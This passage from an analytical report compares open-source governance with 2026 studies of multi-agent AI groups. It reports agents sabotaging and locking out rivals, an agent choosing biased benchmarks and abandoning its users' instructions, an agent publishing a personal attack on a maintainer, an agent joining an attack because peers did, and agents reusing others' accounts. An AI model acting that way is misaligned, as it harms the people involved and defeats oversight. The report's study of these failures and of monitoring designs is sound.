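Dochkina proposes to divide authority over a group of agents into three rings, giving people more control over decisions closer to the purpose of the work. People alone control the innermost ring, which holds the group's mission, its values and each agent's right to sit out a task. The middle ring holds standards, including performance measures and audits. The agents can propose changes to these, but people must approve them. The agents control the outer ring, which holds procedures such as how many agents work at once. They can test alternatives and adopt whichever works best.

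The proposal would give people a clear place to intervene without requiring them to approve every action. But Dochkina has not tested it, and the experiment gives a reason to doubt it. The choice of protocol could change quality by 44%, so procedures are not a minor matter to leave to the agents.

Procedures matter for accountability too. The company that owns the date library could have kept full control of the mission and the standards and still sent out the faulty version, because no procedure required an agent to read objections before merging its work. If agents can change procedures to improve their scores, they might drop such a rule because it slows them down. People would have to recognize in advance which procedures protect accountability and place them in one of the two inner rings.

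### A compiler built without a coordinator

Carlini's compiler was a larger and more practical test of giving agents a few rules and letting them choose their own tasks. Over two weeks in early 2026, its 16 agents wrote 100,000 lines of code without internet access, in nearly 2,000 sessions that cost just under $20,000. The compiler can compile Linux, the core of many operating systems, for three kinds of processor, and it passes 99% of most compiler test suites. Chris Lattner, who created the widely used compiler software LLVM, reviewed the code and compared it to "a competent textbook implementation", Willison reported in a software blog.

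Carlini let each agent choose its own work, and most took whatever seemed the next most obvious problem. But the tests largely determined what counted as a problem. Each failing test was a task with a clear end, and 16 agents could work on 16 failing tests without interfering with one another. Carlini put most of the effort into tests and other feedback, because agents will solve the wrong problem unless the test for success is nearly perfect.

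The arrangement stopped working when the agents tried to compile the Linux kernel. This was one giant task instead of hundreds of small ones, so all the agents hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote one another's fixes. Carlini, not the agents, devised the solution, a test that compiled most of the kernel's files with GCC, a compiler known to work, and a random selection with the agents' compiler. If the kernel then failed, the fault probably lay in that selection. This let each agent look for different bugs in different files.

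This supply of separate, checkable tasks helps explain why letting agents claim tasks worked on the compiler but failed at Cursor, where the agents had nothing to show them that they were making no progress. The way agents claimed tasks also mattered, because a forgotten claim in the compiler project would have blocked only one task, not the whole group. Git also enforced the compiler agents' claims, while Cursor's agents could ignore their lock. The two projects used different models and instructions too, so nobody can say how much each difference mattered.

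The compiler's agents were also less free than the absence of a coordinator suggests. Carlini chose the tests and gave some agents particular jobs, such as removing duplicate code, writing documentation or criticizing the design. The git history recorded the agents' claims, so a reader can at least see which tasks they took up and when.

Even so, the compiler is not ready to replace an established one. The programs it produces run less efficiently than those GCC produces with all optimizations turned off, and it relies on GCC for one step in starting Linux on ordinary PC processors. Carlini, who used to look for security holes in companies' products, worries about programmers releasing software they have never personally checked.

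### Shaping the environment that agents share

Carlini could set the rules because all the agents worked for one person. Agents that belong to different companies have no common owner and are unlikely to accept a common coordinator. In *When AIs Become Unruly Swarms*, Bariach and Law (2026) argue that safety among such agents will depend on the environment in which they meet. Bariach works on AI safety at Microsoft, according to the Cosmos Institute's *Introducing the Cosmos Research Group*, and Law leads research at the institute.

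Bariach and Law imagine a hundred fishing boats that hear a radio warning about whales. Ninety turn back and ten go on fishing. Only the ten come home with a catch, so fewer boats may turn back next time, even though the captains who obeyed did nothing wrong. Similarly, a company might train its agents to behave well and then see them lose business to agents that don't. Bariach and Law add that even a group made up entirely of well-behaved agents can behave badly.

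They still want companies to train safe agents, but they want equal investment in the conditions and incentives under which agents deal with one another. They compare the agents' situation to the philosopher Thomas Hobbes's state of nature, in which people live in distrust and strife because no common power can enforce rules. Law, reputation and shared norms make restraint worthwhile for people, but agents have little of the kind. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) makes the related point that however well a developer trains an agent, the training can't assure anyone who deals with it that some person will answer for its actions if its user orders something illegal.

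The strongest reply is that somebody has to shape the environment, and whoever does gains much of the power a coordinator would have had. Hobbes wanted people to submit to a single ruler, but Baronchelli expects a few platforms to each govern their own agents tightly, with nobody able to settle disputes between them. A platform that sets the rules for millions of transactions may be harder to challenge than a coordinator that works for one company.

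Baronchelli also points out that groups can follow rules nobody wrote. In one experiment, he and his colleagues rewarded agents for choosing the same name as a partner. The agents settled on shared names, and a group could come to strongly prefer one name even when its members individually did not. An inspector could examine every agent and still miss the group's rule. Prices can arise the same way. When Anthropic had agents compete as sellers and removed every direct channel between them, the agents still matched one another's prices to the penny by watching a public list.

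This reply adds a condition to the case for shaping the environment but doesn't defeat it, since a badly designed environment would leave the same powers and unwritten rules in place. Baronchelli asks whether a person harmed by an outcome that many agents jointly produced can reach someone with the authority to put it right, and would divide that authority among several institutions, as financial markets do. On the compiler project, that person was Carlini, who had chosen the tests and could change them. A shopper who overpays because several companies' agents have matched their prices may find that each company can explain its own agent but that none of them set the price.

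## How open-source communities coordinate and settle disputes

Open-source contributors usually can't give one another orders, but they still have to decide whose code to accept and what to do when they disagree. Most of the communities that researchers have studied have leaders, despite open source's reputation for being leaderless. Contributors choose their own work, while a small group usually writes most of the code and decides which changes to accept.

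### How much a few people do

The best-known figures come from the Apache web server, which in the late 1990s ran more than half of the websites in a survey of about seven million. In *A Case Study of Open Source Software Development*, Mockus, Fielding and Herbsleb (2000) used the project's archived emails, code changes and problem reports to work out who did what over about three years. Nobody assigned the work. Of the 388 people who contributed code, the top 15 made more than 83% of the changes and wrote 88% of the added lines.

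More people helped find and fix faults than add features. The top 15 contributors made only 66% of the changes that answered a problem report. About 3,060 people reported problems, and the 15 busiest sent just 5% of the reports. Mockus and colleagues attribute the difference to the risk of interference. Reporting a problem can't disturb anyone else's work and fixing one seldom does, but people who add features need to know in some detail what the others are doing.

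Developers can do most of the work on a project without having power over it. Work can be unevenly divided in company projects too. In one with 101 developers, the top 15 made 77% of the changes. At Apache, power came from belonging to the Apache Group, which started with 8 members and had 25 by the time of the study. Members could vote on any change and write directly to the shared code. A newcomer usually had to contribute for more than six months before the members would vote on letting them in. No one assigned work from above and anyone could join the mailing list, but a group that chose its own members decided which changes to accept.

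Other projects differ widely in how far discussion centers on one person. Crowston and Howison (2005), in *The social structure of Free and Open Source software development*, measured this in the bug discussions of 120 projects. They counted how many people each participant had replied to. If cᵢ is that number for participant i and c* is the highest number in the project, the project's centralization is the sum of the gaps (c* − cᵢ) divided by the largest value that sum could take. It is 1 when one person answers everybody and 0 when everybody replies to the same number of people.

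The centralization scores ranged from 0.13 to 0.99, with an average of 0.56. The project behind curl, a tool for transferring data, scored 0.92, while SquirrelMail, an email program, scored 0.38. Larger projects tended to be less centralized (a correlation of −0.39), perhaps because no one can join every discussion. Crowston and Howison suggest that a large project may be several smaller ones, each with its own center. Their follow-up on 122 projects, *Hierarchy and centralization in Free and Open Source Software team communications* (2006), found that most were quite hierarchical, including some that were not centralized. Both studies measured communication, so they can't show who had the right to accept a change.

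### Leaders nobody chose

*The Tyranny of Structurelessness*, an essay Jo Freeman wrote in the early 1970s, is the classic explanation of why groups without appointed leaders get leaders anyway. Freeman, a political scientist who was active in the American women's liberation movement, argued that any group that lasts will develop a structure. If the group refuses to set one up openly, friends who talk outside meetings will settle matters among themselves. Other members may not know how the group makes its decisions, or even that these friends are making them. Because the group never gave the friends their power, it has no procedure for taking that power away.

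Freeman recommends that groups give particular people particular powers by an open procedure, make them answer to the group, and spread and rotate the powers, but does not conclude that every group needs a boss. *The emergence of governance norms in volunteer-driven open source communities* (Boehm, 2019) similarly advises open-source projects to write down the rules that protect contributors' authority if they want contributors to keep it.

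Freeman's argument, drawn from experience of small political groups, also fits a software project from the 1990s. Crowston and Howison retell the programmer Alan Cox's account of an attempt to run Linux on the 8086, a very old processor. Only two or three people had both the skill and the interest to do the work, but many others had opinions. The skilled programmers set their email programs to delete the others' messages unread. They called themselves a core team, which Cox describes as "a polite word for a clique". The project stalled, partly because the beginners never got the help they needed to become useful.

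There is also some statistical evidence that power concentrates as communities grow. In the early twentieth century, the sociologist Robert Michels argued that as democratic organizations grow, a small and lasting leadership takes control and starts to put its own interests first, which he called the iron law of oligarchy. Shaw and Hill (2014), in *Laboratories of Oligarchy*, tested this on 683 wikis, websites that their users write and edit together. For each week of a wiki's life, they recorded whether it had appointed a new administrator, what share of the edits to policy pages administrators had made, and how often administrators had undone the edits of experienced contributors. They included the last measure because undoing an experienced contributor's work, unlike the routine undoing of vandalism, suggests that leaders and members want different things.

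Shaw and Hill found support for Michels's law. Technical limits can't explain the result, since a wiki can appoint any number of administrators. But an undone edit is evidence of disagreement rather than abuse of power, and findings about wikis may not apply to software projects. Not every wiki has to become an oligarchy, either. *Governance, Organization, and Democracy on the Internet*, a study of how Wikipedia's policy on verifiable information developed, identifies many factors that slow or prevent oligarchy there.

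### How communities come to write rules

The developers of Debian, a free operating system based on Linux, established formal leadership after informal leadership failed. In *The Emergence of Governance in an Open Source Community*, O'Mahony and Ferraro (2007) traced the project from 1993 to 2006 through interviews, election platforms and more than 17,000 mailing-list messages. At first the founder made decisions after listening to contributors. In 1996 the founder left and handed the project to a trusted colleague without consulting the members. The new leader took the title of president and began projects to manage Debian's growth. Members resisted what some saw as autocracy, but no rules defined the leader's authority. The leader proposed sharing that authority with an elected board. Over the following months members lost confidence in the leader, and some persuaded him or her to withdraw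 from the project's first election.

The next leader promised to be less directive and led the drafting of a constitution, which 357 developers ratified. It provides for an elected project leader, who has to follow the consensus of the developers and has no more say over the code than any other developer. The developers can overrule or remove the leader by a general vote, called a general resolution. A technical committee, separate from the leader, can settle technical disputes where developers' responsibilities overlap.

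Debian's members were wary of strong leaders, yet between 1999 and 2006 no candidate who promised a hands-off approach won an election. The winners from 2003 onward promised to coordinate and motivate people. In 2006 some developers tried and failed to remove the leader. By then the members had an agreed way to decide such matters, which they had previously lacked.

Personal ties still seemed to matter, as Freeman would have expected. O'Mahony and Ferraro found that in 2003, members of the project's leadership team maintained about as many software packages as the average developer but had met 43 other developers in person, compared with about 9. However, the team had only about eight members, and some may have met so many people because they already held their posts.

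Few open-source projects write a constitution. On GitHub, the most widely used website for hosting such projects, whoever starts a project controls it by default. Oliveira, Conte and colleagues (2026), in *Governance in Practice*, searched 8,000 popular projects there and found a file with "governance" in its name in only 72. Some of the others may keep their rules elsewhere, such as on a foundation's website.

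Of the 133 roles that these files defined, 50 were versions of the core maintainer. One maintainer might review code, sort bug reports, help newcomers and represent the project in public. Oliveira and colleagues call this the "Maintainer Paradox", since the documents concentrate power in the people who are supposed to distribute it. The same title also meant different things in different projects, so an outsider can't tell from the word "maintainer" what that person is allowed to decide.

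Open-source projects' written rules seem to cover more roles and actions over time. *Patterns in the Transition From Founder-Leadership to Community Governance of Open Source* (Noori, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) compared the earliest and latest governance files of projects on GitHub, using software to identify whom each rule applied to, what it was about, and whether it permitted or required something. The average file went from 3.46 kinds of role to 3.95, and from 3.86 kinds of action to 4.46. Less than half of each increase remained in a comparison of equal amounts of text from the two versions. Rules about oversight bodies rose from 1.6% to 2.7% of the total, while the share about project leaders showed no clear change. Projects seem to add other roles without removing their leaders.

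*A Human Behavioral Baseline for Collective Governance in Software Projects* (Noori, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports the same increases from the same set of files, so the two papers count as one piece of evidence. That evidence is fairly weak on the question of power, because only 279 of the 637 projects had versions from different days, and a project's members may not follow its written rules.

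### Getting work done without orders

A project without a boss to divide up the work depends on code that comes in separable parts. Apache's designers kept the functions that every website needs apart from optional features, which they put in modules. Outsiders wrote well over 100 further modules without changing the core. Debian had more than 9,000 packages by the mid-2000s, all with a standard interface to the rest of the system. A package has a maintainer who reviews other people's changes to it, so the right to accept changes is divided among hundreds of people.

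Contributors find work by looking at what is missing or broken. At Apache, anyone could report a problem to a public database, and a file stored with the code listed urgent problems, open questions and release plans. Developers mostly picked problems in parts of the code they already knew. They deferred to the person who had written a part, but that person had no special right to control it. Of 42 frequently changed files, 40 had at least two developers who each made more than a tenth of the changes.

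Contributors also coordinate through the code itself. A failing test or an unfinished function shows a newcomer what needs doing without anyone asking for it. This is a form of stigmergy, or coordination through traces. Apache made the traces easier to notice by automatically emailing every change to a public list, which the core developers were responsible for reading.

Many projects now run automated tests on each pull request, so a contributor can learn within minutes that a change has broken something, and the maintainer doesn't have to find the fault by hand. The tests can't determine whether the change belongs in the project, so people still decide that.

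Apache's developers chose their own tasks, yet they still resolved half of all problem reports within a day and 90% within 140 days. They resolved problems faster in the parts that most websites used than in optional features, although nobody told them to. The priority that a reporter gave a problem made no difference to how quickly they resolved it.

But volunteers tend to leave dull work undone. Few of Apache's developers watched the problem database, which was awkward to use, so the project relied on one or two people to sort the reports. Before each release, a core developer volunteered as release manager, decided which problems had to be fixed first and controlled access to the code. This gave Apache a temporary coordinator for the work that was done worst when developers chose their own tasks. Debian had similar trouble finishing its releases, and in 2000 a candidate for project leader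 called the long wait between them a chronic problem.

Apache also let many errors reach its users. After release, users found 2.64 defects per thousand lines of added code, compared with 0.1 to 0.7 in four commercial projects. The companies had tested their software as a whole before releasing it, and Apache had no such stage. Before that testing, three of the commercial projects had 5.7 to 6.9 defects per thousand lines, so Apache's developers may have made fewer mistakes, or caught more while reviewing one another's changes. Mockus and colleagues warn that the projects were not closely matched. Apache was probably also used much more heavily, which would have exposed more of its defects.

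They also suspect that this way of working has a size limit, because a core of more than 10 to 15 people would struggle to keep track of one another's changes. A project that needs a larger core would have to give groups firm ownership of separate parts and become, in effect, several related projects.

### Reviewing first or merging first

Maintainers usually review a change before they merge it. In Distribution, a project for storing and delivering packaged software, a set number of reviewers must approve each change. Review can stop a mistake before other people build on it, but it also makes contributors wait and lets maintainers turn down work because they dislike the idea or the person. Some projects relax the rule for people they trust. Kopia, a backup program, lets established contributors change the shared code directly, and other members review those changes afterward.

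Pieter Hintjens, the founder of ZeroMQ, a library that programs use to send one another messages, wrote a set of rules for the project called the Collective Code Construction Contract. A patch, or proposed change, should solve one problem that people agree is real, and it has to pass the project's tests. The maintainers must quickly merge a patch that does both, whether or not they like it. Anyone who thinks it was a bad idea can submit another patch that improves or reverses it. Maintainers aren't supposed to merge their own patches unless the other maintainers fail to respond.

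Hintjens argued that long reviews drive newcomers away and give maintainers too much power, whereas a merged mistake is easy to repair and stays on record as evidence of who made it. The rule removes most of the maintainers' discretion over acceptance, but some hierarchy remains because administrators still choose the maintainers. Other people may build on a mistake before anyone notices it, so fast repair matters a great deal, and the tests have to catch any mistake that can't wait for a later repair. Hintjens based his case on experience with ZeroMQ, not on a comparison with similar projects that reviewed first.

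### Silence and vetoes at Apache

Apache's developers settle most questions without a vote. A developer proposes a change, or simply makes it, and it stands if nobody objects. They count silence as consent because volunteers in different time zones can't vote on everything. A member with voting rights can veto a change to the code, but the veto counts only if it comes with a valid technical reason. The author then has to revise the change, withdraw it or persuade the objector, even if every other member supports it. Nobody can veto a release, which needs only a majority and at least three votes in favor.

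This takes very little effort as long as people agree. When they don't, one person can block something that everyone else wants, and the argument may go on for weeks. Silence may also mean only that nobody looked. Requiring people to give reasons for their objections at least leaves a public record of who objected and why.

The power to veto changes doesn't make developers want to work together. The Apache Software Foundation's Avalon project, which developed a set of Java components, closed in 2004 after long disagreements among its developers, and the work continued in several separate projects.

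### A committee and a general vote at Debian

In 2013 Debian's developers had to choose a new init system, the program that starts first when a computer is switched on and then starts the others. The main candidates were systemd and Upstart. Supporters of systemd thought it was better designed, and other software was coming to depend on it. Opponents thought it did too many jobs that should be left to separate programs. The choice affected many packages, so no single maintainer could make it.

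The question went to Debian's technical committee, which needs a three-quarters majority to overrule a developer but only an ordinary majority where responsibilities overlap. In February 2014 its eight members split evenly between the two systems, and the chair, Bdale Garbee, used his casting vote to choose systemd. One person therefore decided the most bitter dispute in the project's history, but under rules that the developers had approved in advance.

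The argument continued after the committee's decision. Ian Jackson, a committee member who had led the drafting of the constitution, proposed a general resolution to stop packages from depending on a single init system. In November 2014 the developers voted that no resolution on the subject was necessary, which left the decision in place.

Debian reached a decision, but three committee members resigned their seats that month, and Joey Hess, one of the project's best-known developers, left Debian altogether. Some opponents of systemd started a fork called Devuan, which made its first stable release in 2017. Debian's developers voted on init systems again in 2019 and chose to focus on systemd while supporting work on alternatives. Mateos-Garcia and Steinmueller, in *The institutions of open source software*, had earlier traced both Debian's growth and its conflicts to its decentralized authority.

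### From one leader to a council at Python

The developers of the programming language Python had a simpler way to end disputes. Anyone could write a Python Enhancement Proposal (PEP) and the developers would debate it, but Python's creator, Guido van Rossum, had the last word. He held the half-joking title of "benevolent dictator for life". A single leader can keep a language consistent and end arguments that would otherwise drag on, but also becomes the target of criticism from those who lose.

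In 2018 Python's developers fought over PEP 572, which would let programmers name a value inside a longer expression. Supporters said it would shorten common pieces of code, and critics said it would make code harder to read. Van Rossum accepted it, then stepped down in July, worn out by the fight, and named no successor. Python had no agreed procedure for replacing its leader, and for the next six months nobody had the authority to approve major changes to the language.

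Noori and colleagues note that Python's developers collected proposals for a new form of government through the existing PEP system and drew on the example of Django, a web framework that had earlier given up its own single-leader model. In December 2018 they chose, from seven proposals, a steering council of five members. Python thus kept a central authority over which proposals are accepted, but the core developers now elect that authority and can remove it by a two-thirds vote. No more than two council members may work for the same employer. Van Rossum won a seat on the first council in early 2019, with one vote of the five.

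### The fork and reunion of Node.js

Contributors who can't change a project's decisions can also fork it. Node.js, which lets programmers run JavaScript outside a web browser, belonged in practice to Joyent, a company that held the trademark and controlled the releases. By 2014 many of the most active contributors were frustrated with slow releases and their lack of influence. Late that year some of them started a fork called io.js, with a technical committee that tried to reach consensus and voted when it couldn't. They released the first version in January 2015.

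For several months programmers had to choose between two versions or test their work on both, and developers repeated one another's work. But the fork showed Joyent that the project's contributors could carry on without the company. Joyent agreed to hand Node.js over to an independent foundation, where the two groups reunited. They released a combined version in September 2015, under governance much like the kind io.js had adopted.

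The right to fork limits a maintainer's power without any vote or appeal, since a maintainer who ignores contributors may lose them. The strength of this limit depends on how many would leave. Joyent had to respond because so many of its main contributors had left. Far fewer people left Debian for Devuan, and Debian kept systemd. A fork doesn't settle who was right, and users have to work out which version to trust and whom to ask for repairs.

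### The projects that researchers didn't see

Nearly all this evidence comes from projects that did well enough for someone to study them. Crowston and Howison drew their sample from the website SourceForge, which hosted more than 50,000 projects at the time. Only 140 of them had more than seven developers and more than 100 bug reports. Shaw and Hill started with 76,473 wikis and kept those in the top 1% by number of contributors. Oliveira and colleagues chose projects by popularity. O'Mahony and Ferraro picked Debian because it had lasted a long time and changed leaders successfully.

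Selecting projects that survived makes it hard to tell which rules helped. Debian had a constitution, a committee and a general vote, and it survived its dispute over systemd, but other projects may have had the same institutions and collapsed. Projects with a stubborn single leader may fail more or less often than one would guess from the survivors. A community whose founders fell out in the first few months would probably have left too few bug reports to be counted.

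## Whether open-source methods work for AI agents

Agents already use the tools of open-source development, but these tools depend on certain facts about human contributors that may not be true of agents.

Open-source contributors usually keep the same name for years, so maintainers learn whose work to trust, and carelessness can damage a contributor's reputation. Contributors differ in training and experience, so one may notice what another missed. They are free to leave, as Joyent learned when Node.js split, so maintainers have a reason to listen to them. Their time is scarce, so they hesitate to write a change nobody wants or prolong an argument. Most also want to avoid quarrels with people they will have to work with again.

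Anthropic's August 2026 study of agents in groups is relevant to most of these five conditions, though Anthropic did not design it to test them. The agents ran on several generations of Claude models, so the study also shows what changes as models improve.

### Building a game through pull requests

Anthropic asked groups of 10 to 80 agents to build a browser-based text fantasy game. Each group had 12 hours and shared a forum and a code repository. Anthropic let some groups form their own teams, gave others a list of teams to form, such as programming and play-testing, and told the rest to take assignments from a "CEO" agent. Only the CEO arrangement made assignment hierarchical, and all three left the forum open to everyone.

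These instructions made little difference. Every version produced bad games, with baffling interfaces and a pace that didn't suit human players. That is weak evidence against hierarchy, because game quality can't distinguish the structures if all the games are bad. The published pull request figures don't help either, since they average the three versions together.

The model generation mattered much more. Agents running Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, the oldest models in the study, worked on the same files, and their changes often conflicted. They tended to abandon the pull requests instead of resolving the conflicts. In groups of 80, the Sonnet 4.6 agents opened 876 pull requests and the Opus 4.6 agents opened 980, but they closed few of them. The share they merged fell steeply as the groups grew.

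Agents running Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of their pull requests, but largely by staying out of one another's files. Anthropic measured this with a code-sharing score. For each file an agent worked on, the score takes the share that other agents wrote. It then averages these shares, weighting each file by the agent's own share. An agent that wrote all of one file and half of another would score (1 × 0 + 0.5 × 0.5) / 1.5, or about 0.17. A reader's commentary, *notes on patterns and problems in emerging multiagent*, points out that this weighting keeps an agent from looking collaborative just by making tiny edits to other agents' files. Only Sonnet 5 had both a fairly high score and a high merge rate.

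It can make sense for agents to work separately. Apache and Debian also divided their code so that contributors wouldn't interfere with one another, and changes are easier to trace when a file has only one author. But the parts still have to fit together, and an agent that never reads the other agents' files won't catch mistakes in them.

The pull requests were probably abandoned partly because they took so little effort to make. A person who has spent a weekend on a change has a reason to see it through, or to ask beforehand whether anyone wants it, but an agent can simply write another. Anthropic notes that explaining a task takes an agent about as much effort as doing it, whereas people may hold many meetings before they start work. Any person who has to review the results still has limited time, and the 980 pull requests arrived at more than one a minute.

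### Searching for software flaws

Agents did better at a job in which they couldn't easily interfere with one another's work. Anthropic had 45 agents running Mythos Preview search for security flaws, with an arbiter judging their findings. An agent that missed a flaw did not spoil the others' work. Apache's volunteers had the same advantage when they reported bugs. The 45 agents built their own tools and found 266 flaws, while agents that worked separately, each on code that Anthropic had assigned, found 21.

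This result doesn't clearly favor self-organization, because the group used 27 million tokens and the separate agents used 6.5 million. Anthropic had also told the separate agents to look in the core code, and about half of the flaws the group found were outside it. Anthropic judges that, within the core code, the two methods used a similar number of tokens per flaw found.

The group missed 9 of the 21 flaws that the separate agents found, even though it used four times as many tokens. With Opus 4.8, the group found 41 flaws but missed 11 of the 14 that the separate agents found. Agents that search wherever they expect to find the most flaws may leave other code unexamined, much as volunteers leave dull work undone. A company that needs every part of its software checked would still have to assign some of the searching.

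### Agents with incompatible goals

The agents in both experiments shared a goal. To see what happens when agents have different goals, Anthropic gave three copies of a model access to the same Python program and told each to translate it into a different language. The copies were initially unaware of each other. Anthropic ran 120 episodes for each model, each lasting up to four hours.

With every model, the agents soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose, and began to sabotage one another's work and protect their own. Anthropic sorted the endings into three kinds. An episode ended by force if one agent locked the others out, by passivity if all but one refused to go on, and by truce if they all agreed on a way to stop.

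With Mythos 5, 98% of the episodes ended in a truce. Sonnet 5 came second, according to the reader's commentary. Most episodes with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled, with dozens unresolved when time ran out. Most episodes with Opus 4.8 and the Mythos models settled within two hours. In many of the truces, the agents apologized, removed their hostile code and asked for a person to intervene.

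Despite the 98% figure, Mythos 5 agents did not always behave well throughout. In some episodes, one of them first won by force, then undid what it had done and made a truce. Anthropic warns that more capable models can act forcefully more quickly, so they may do serious damage before they make peace.

Some Mythos 5 agents settled the matter with a contest to see which language performed best. In one case, the agent working in Rust looked for measures that would seem neutral but favor Rust. It won, and the losers let it take over the program. Open-source developers might also hold a contest on technical merit, but they would be deciding about their own project. These agents gave up what their users had told them to do without giving the users a say.

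Anthropic describes an agent that published a personal attack on a maintainer of matplotlib, a charting library, after the maintainer rejected its pull request. The agent was trying to get the decision reversed. People have done similar things, but other projects may be less welcoming to someone who does so under a name they keep using.

Open-source developers who can't agree can fork the project. An agent can copy code as easily as anyone, but its instructions usually tie it to one program. Its departure would also put less pressure on whoever stayed, because a company can replace an agent by starting another copy. Joyent could not easily replace the people who left Node.js. The right to fork still protects the agents' owners, if they notice that something is wrong.

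### Agents that think alike

Copies of one model often make the same choice even when they have many options. When 30 agents started work on the fantasy game, 18 gave their code branches the same name. In a writing workshop, several agents independently called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission", although Anthropic had suggested no subject. When Anthropic told each agent in a group to build something impressive, more than half chose either a ray tracer, which draws pictures by simulating light, or a compiler that can compile itself. Agents with similar projects ran into similar failures, even though they could talk to one another.

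This weakens code review, because a second reviewer helps only by noticing what the first one missed. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) measured the effect among agents that answered forecasting questions. If the errors of n forecasters have an average correlation of ρ, the group is equivalent to n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent forecasters. ρ is 0 if their errors are unrelated and 1 if they always go wrong together. For agents running the same model, ρ was about 0.68, so ten of them were equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters. At that correlation, even an unlimited number would be equivalent to fewer than 1.5. As a group, the ten were right 67.6% of the time, no better than one agent working alone, which was right 70.2% of the time.

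One possible remedy is to mix models from different companies. In the same study, this lowered ρ to about 0.40, which made ten agents equivalent to 2.2 independent forecasters. Other results are less encouraging. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions, while the figure for human forecasters is typically 0.1 to 0.3. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026) found that pooling three different models raised accuracy by about 1 percentage point. If the models' errors had been independent, pooling would have raised it by about 9.

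The benefit also depends on the task. *The Interaction Tax* (2026) compared three companies' models and found that their scores tended to rise and fall together on a route-planning problem (correlations of 0.38 to 0.50) but to move in opposite directions on a chemistry problem (−0.45 to −0.20). A developer therefore can't judge how varied a group is by counting the companies whose models it uses. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) makes the same point. Checking whether the models make different mistakes on the intended task would be safer. Giving agents different information may also help, as Cursor does with its reviewers.

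Agents that think alike may need less discussion to divide up work, although they are poor at checking one another. *Can LLM Agents Coordinate Without Negotiation?* (2026) had agents settle clashes, mostly over goals, without discussing them. With five of the seven models, the agents agreed on more than 90% of the clashes in the first round. They also finished sooner on average than when a fixed rule gave priority to the agent with the lowest number.

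Agreement among agents can also make bad behavior spread. Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes an OpenAI agent that took part in an attack on the company Hugging Face and reasoned that it should continue because its peers were doing the same. Anderson recommends that an agent monitoring others run a different model from theirs, ideally one from a different family.

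### Trust and reputation

Open-source maintainers learn over time whose reports to believe. Anthropic tested whether an agent could do the same by giving it 10 to 15 decisions, such as which of two routes to take, and four sources of information, one of which lied at a fixed rate. The agent could have identified the liar by comparing the sources' overlapping reports, but nobody warned it that any source might be unreliable. Newer models did better. At higher rates of lying, Mythos 5 still chose correctly about 85% of the time, while the Sonnet models fell to 62%. The test included only one liar, and several that supported one another's stories would be harder to catch.

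Agents also need to believe an agent that is right when all the others disagree. Anthropic compares the groups of agents that failed to pool their private facts with human groups, in which people either never mention what only they know or stop pressing it once everyone else agrees. Making agents more skeptical in general would protect them from liars but make this problem worse. Reputations are supposed to help agents judge whom to trust.

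A reputation has to belong to someone, though. An account name on a pull request may stay the same while its owner changes the model behind it, and an agent with a bad record can start again under a new name. Agents can also share accounts. Anderson reports that during security tests by the UK AI Security Institute, copies of Mythos 5 used GitHub accounts that other agents had created.

Agents may not make good use of an accurate record even when they can see it. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had six models play games in which each player gains by acting selfishly but all do better if everyone cooperates. They told every agent to maximize its own points. They compared several arrangements that could make cooperation worthwhile, scoring each on a scale where 0 is what players earn if all are selfish and 1 is what they earn if all cooperate.

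| Arrangement | How it works | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| None | Agents play once | 0.07 |
| Reputation with a longer record | Agents meet new partners and see their past moves and those of their earlier partners | 0.23 |
| Reputation | Agents meet new partners and see their past moves | 0.32 |
| Repetition | Agents keep playing with the same partners | 0.59 |
| Mediation | A mediator chooses moves for agents that delegate to it, by a plan they all know | 0.70 |
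| Contracts | Agents agree in advance on payments that depend on what each does | 0.80 |

Reputation was the least effective arrangement, and it worked even less well when agents saw more of the record. Agents cooperated less with partners who had just cooperated than with partners who had no record. In theory, all of these arrangements except the simpler form of reputation can sustain full cooperation equally well. Earlier trials in which reputation did help often had a favorable start. *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026) mentions one that depended on good initial conditions and another that included deliberately altruistic agents.

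Mediation and contracts worked better, but they are less like open source. The agents proposed and voted on the terms themselves, but once they had agreed, the game enforced the terms automatically. Outside a game, a person, company or program would have to enforce them.

### Votes among agents

Agents can write rules and vote on them, with mixed results. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026), agents that shared a fishery proposed laws, and a program returned faulty proposals for revision before the vote. This raised the share of communities that survived intact by 22.5 percentage points when fish were plentiful, but gave no advantage when scarcity was severe enough to be fatal.

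In *Emergence World*, Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026) let agents govern simulated towns for 15 days. Each town had ten agents, and a proposal needed 70% approval to pass. In a town where all ten ran Claude Sonnet 4.6, everyone survived and nobody committed a crime. The agents cast 332 votes on 58 proposals, and 98% of the votes were in favor. Akkil and colleagues consider any rate above 85% close to automatic approval. The agents may have had little to disagree about because they all ran the same model.

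A town with models from four companies had the most voting and came close to gridlock. Only three of its agents survived. The town hall recorded a proposal to create another agent as implemented, and two survivors wrote a welcome letter, but the new agent never appeared. A vote has no effect unless someone carries out the decision, which at Debian would be the developers themselves. Models also behaved differently in the mixed town than among copies of themselves, so a company that tests its agents only with each other can't be sure how they will act around other companies' models.

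*AgentCity* (2026) reports that in earlier trials, voting methods that compare candidates in pairs gave more accurate results than choosing the candidate with the most votes, and were less affected by corrupted agents. But the voters in those trials never voted strategically or formed hostile blocs.

Agents seem reluctant to enforce their own rules. In *Internal vs. External* (2026), groups that wrote their own constitutions tended to avoid punishing members. One group decided that shortfalls in contributions would be deducted "automatically", although the simulation had no mechanism for deducting them. In the same kind of game, an outside optimization process chose a rule that told agents to spend their own tokens punishing free riders.

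### Sanctions and vetoes

Punishment may not work well anyway. In *Guardrails Between Agents*, Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin (2026) rebuilt Akkil and colleagues' town with ten agents running a Grok model, from the model family whose agents had been the most violent in the original. The agents could steal, start fires, and intimidate or punch one another. In some runs, agents could report these acts and the system punished the offender. In others, a program blocked the acts before they took effect.

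The veto stopped every crime it covered. Punishment did not change the punished agents' behavior. In one study, offenders typically committed another crime within an hour of game time, and some targeted the agents that had reported them. Recording every action under a digital signature also made no difference by itself. Open-source communities keep a public record too, but people read it and may think less of a careless contributor.

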